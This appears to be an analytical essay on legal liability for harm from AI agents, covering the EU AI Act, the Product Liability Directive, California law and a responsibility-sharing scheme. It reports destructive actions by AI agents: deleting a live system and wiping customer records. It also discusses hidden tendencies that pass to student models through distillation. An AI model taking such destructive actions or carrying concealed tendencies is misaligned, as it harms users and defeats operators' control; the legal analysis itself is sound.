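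People looking for a human to hold responsible can also choose the wrong one. Medsker and Virmani report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system, and that Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. They object that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because someone at Amazon, though not necessarily the engineer, could have narrowed the permissions or extended to agents the rule that two people must approve a change.

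Product liability law avoids some of this argument by letting a victim recover the full loss from any one of the liable companies. The companies then divide the cost among themselves. The work of tracing the behaviour falls to them because they hold the records, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result. But a company with a minor role may pay for everything if the others are insolvent. And if the company that paid doesn't think it's worth pursuing the others, nobody may ever discover where the behaviour came from.

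### Computing shares from causation and foresight

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to calculate shares of responsibility from evidence instead. (This is not the group that recorded how its desktop agent used skills.) Their scheme has two inputs for each party p.

- κ(p) is the fall in the probability of harm if an investigator neutralises p's relevant decisions and holds other conditions fixed "where meaningful".
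- f(p) is 1 if a reasonably informed actor in p's role should have foreseen the harm at some time before it happened, and 0 otherwise.

Each party's share r(p) is proportional to κ(p) × f(p), where f(p) is the party's foresight. The institutional share, r_inst, is whatever the parties do not bear, so all the shares add up to 1. It falls on institutions that failed to prevent or absorb the harm when they could have, for example through certification, monitoring or a compensation fund. The non-evasion condition also requires that every party with positive κ and positive foresight have a share above 0.

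An objective standard for foresight is sensible because a company then gains nothing by neglecting its own tests. The timing is more questionable, because A could learn about subliminal transfer after releasing its model but before C's loss, and would then count as having foreseen the harm. That is fair only if A could still have done something useful, such as warning its users.

The scheme fails in the case with one executor, C, and two possible suppliers. κ is 1 for C but 0 for each supplier, because either supplier could replace the other. Both suppliers therefore get a share of 0, even if they knew exactly what their files would do. Non-evasion doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when κ is above 0. If C couldn't have foreseen the loss, all of it falls on institutions.

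A supplier could therefore erase its own responsibility by arranging for a duplicate, the laundering that Sardianos and colleagues warn about. An investigator might avoid this by holding the unused file fixed, which would raise κ to 1 for the supplier whose file C installed. This doesn't work for two agents that act at the same moment, but replacing κ with a Shapley share would cover both situations. In the executor case, each supplier would get a share of 1/6 if all three parties could have foreseen the harm.

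The rules also don't determine the size of the shares. Since r_inst, the institutions' share, is whatever remains, C's share could be 1, leaving nothing for institutions, or 0.5, leaving them half. Both would satisfy every condition. If no institution had the power to prevent the loss, nobody bears the remainder.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an agent that navigates websites. A monitor estimated a 51% risk of failure after a badly aimed search and 43% after the agent turned to an outside search engine. They attribute the first risk to the skill's developer and the second to the platform's operator. But these percentages are predictions of failure and don't establish who was at fault. Calculating numerical shares of responsibility would also require weights for aspects such as standards, regulation and professional practice, and the parties are supposed to set those weights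 before deployment. Hu and colleagues expect disputes over the weights and want those disputes to take place openly. B and C had no dealings before the loss, so they could not have agreed on weights.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mostly creates duties towards regulators rather than rights to compensation. It distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use one. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device.

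In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of these duties in a regulation known as the Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

| Duty | Who has it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
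| Tell a company that takes over as provider about known failure modes | The original provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper, probably the later dates in practice |

As for the last row, the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the article on incident reports. Until those rules apply, the article presumably doesn't require any reports.

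Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act (2024), a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning about the incident. This is a much lower standard than proving ancestry or running control students. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission has not yet published its final guidance on these reports.

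Under the amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a serious incident can be one that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". Harm caused by an inherited tendency could therefore qualify if it is of a listed kind, such as serious harm to health or property.

A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider. The original provider then has to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, which is what an investigator would want from A. However, this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, so A could avoid it by adding a sentence to its licence.

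Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the information they will provide. The Act exempts those who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence, so B's skill file would probably be exempt.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on 150 examples or training a student on a few hundred plans uses far less. The threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a change is, and Dang and colleagues' teacher became destructive with very little computing power.

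An agent that tidies up a company's customer accounts is probably not high-risk, in which case C would have no duty under the Act to keep logs or report the loss, even after 2028.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Compensation depends more on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies first market or put into use after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. If A released its model in early 2026 and the loss occurred a year later, the old rules would apply to A's model, but the new ones might apply to B's file.

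The new directive expressly includes software and imposes strict liability. But it compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. C is a company and its customer records are business data, so C could not claim under the directive. If C also stored its customers' family photographs and its agent deleted them, the customers could have a claim.

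They would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts must help them with several presumptions, all of which a defendant can rebut:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
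- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

The last presumption would help most with distilled models. A customer can't be expected to pay for a hundred control students, but could perhaps offer a lineage test and a few trials. The courts will have to decide how much evidence makes a causal link "likely", and they have not yet had a case under the directive.

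A claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That would help against B, but a customer who has never heard of A can't name it as a defendant. The duty to disclose is also limited to evidence the defendant has. If B deleted its filtered plans long before anyone complained, it could argue that it hasn't breached that duty. The customer would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, even though B's deletion might have made proof so difficult.

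When several companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the rest. B couldn't pay a customer less by arguing that C had no backup, since the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's failings. A disclaimer in B's file wouldn't help it against the customer either. The directive therefore reduces the need for exact tracing, but the customer still has to connect the damage with at least one liable company.

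A company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. B might once have used it for its student's hidden tendency, but it would be much harder to use for the skill file, which anyone could read.

No comparable EU rules cover claims based on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for these claims. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, although Hu and colleagues still discuss it as a source of law. C's claim against B therefore depends on national law.

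### California and the American courts

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section took effect on 1 January 2026. It would stop B from arguing that its agent wrote and published the file on its own.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to the fault of another person or organisation. B could therefore argue that C should have read the file, and A could argue that B chose the training data. The section rules out one defence, but it does not help a claimant prove where a behaviour came from.

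No American court seems to have decided a case about harm from a skill that one AI agent passed to another. In 2024, a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the theory that Workday, whose software screened applications, was acting as the employers' agent in the legal sense. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. That dispute concerns unauthorised access, and neither case requires a court to trace a learned behaviour to its source.

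### When nobody can identify the source

Courts have long dealt with harm that any one of several defendants could have caused. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye, but he couldn't show which of them had fired it. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't fired the shot, a rule known as alternative liability.

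Market-share liability can apply when any of many companies could have caused the harm. Many companies made the drug DES to the same formula, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer years later, when few could identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claimant to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the DES the claimant's mother took. Most American courts have refused to extend this rule to products that differ in how dangerous they are.

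If B trained its student on plans from several teachers, any of which could have supplied the tendency to delete, alternative liability fits poorly. The two hunters had both been careless towards the victim, both were before the court, and only one had hit him. Here, A had a legitimate reason to train a model to delete spam, a teacher may be a private model that its owner has withdrawn, and several teachers may have strengthened the same tendency together.

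Market shares fit even worse, because teachers are not interchangeable. Suppose one teacher wrote 80% of the plans but had different starting weights from the student, while another wrote 20% and had the same starting weights. Dividing liability by the amount of text would put 80% on the first. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, the median gain was 0.8 points for different models and 35.3 for identical ones. If we crudely assume that the effect grows in proportion to the amount of text, the second teacher would be responsible for 7.06/(0.64 + 7.06), or about 92%.

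The victim also needs such a rule less than the daughters did, because everyone can identify B, which chose the teachers, filtered their plans and trained the student. The rule would matter mainly if B were insolvent or wanted the teachers' owners to share the cost.

Market-share liability fits copied skill files better. If 42 publishers offer the same harmful instruction and C's log records only the skill's name, the copies are interchangeable, as the DES doses were. A court could divide liability among the publishers by number of installs, if the registry's counts were more reliable than those on skills.sh. Recording a hash at installation would make this division unnecessary.

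### What A, B, C and the registry would have to prove

Customers could claim most easily against C. EU data protection law requires a company to protect personal data against accidental loss and to be able to restore it. If customers suffered damage because C broke these rules, they could claim compensation without knowing that A or B existed. To avoid liability, C would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the loss, which it could hardly do without a recent backup. In the original case, though, most customers would have lost very little, and C itself would be the main victim.

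C would therefore want to recover its loss from B. To succeed in negligence, C would have to prove that B owed a duty to strangers who installed a free file, and that B was careless to let an agent publish without review. Causation would be easier to prove. On the invented replay figures used earlier, the probability that the loss would not have happened without the file's deletion instruction is (0.90 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 89%. B would reply that C could have read the file, limited its agent's permissions and kept a backup. Many legal systems would reduce C's damages for these failings, and some restrict claims for purely financial loss, so C might well bear most of the loss itself.

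If family photographs were lost, the customers could also claim against B under the Product Liability Directive as the maker of a defective component. They would have to show that C had integrated B's file into its agent and that C counted as the agent's manufacturer, which is plausible if C assembled the agent for its own use. B's best argument would be that its file is not a product. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and a plain-English skill file falls somewhere between an e-book and a program. A skill that includes a script is easier to class as software. Publishing the file for free wouldn't protect B if it did so in the course of business.

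A is the least exposed to liability. Distillation passed on only text that A's model had written, not any part of the model, so a claimant would struggle to show that A had supplied a component. If B had instead built its agent on A's weights, A could count as a manufacturer because it had substantially modified the open-weight model. It could then escape liability by proving that the defect concerned a part it had not modified. A neural network has no separable parts of this kind, so A's best evidence would be that the original model and other models built from it delete just as readily. In negligence, a claimant would have to show that A should have foreseen the harm and that the harm probably would not have happened without A's fine-tuning. The second point would be hard to prove on most of the figures above.

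The registry might count as a distributor under the directive. If no manufacturer or importer in the EU could be identified, a customer could ask the registry to name one or to name its own supplier. The registry would be liable if it didn't do so within a month. A registry that knows only an account name may not be able to do this. Outside the directive, EU law generally protects hosting services until they know about illegal content and fail to remove it. In the United States, the registry would probably rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over what other people publish.

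Holding the registry liable for helping a malicious publisher would also be difficult. Just Security cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil terrorism case in which the US Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". A registry that treats every publisher alike would rarely meet that standard. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, however, the registry would be an obvious candidate for the institutional share, because it could have screened the file before C's agent loaded it.
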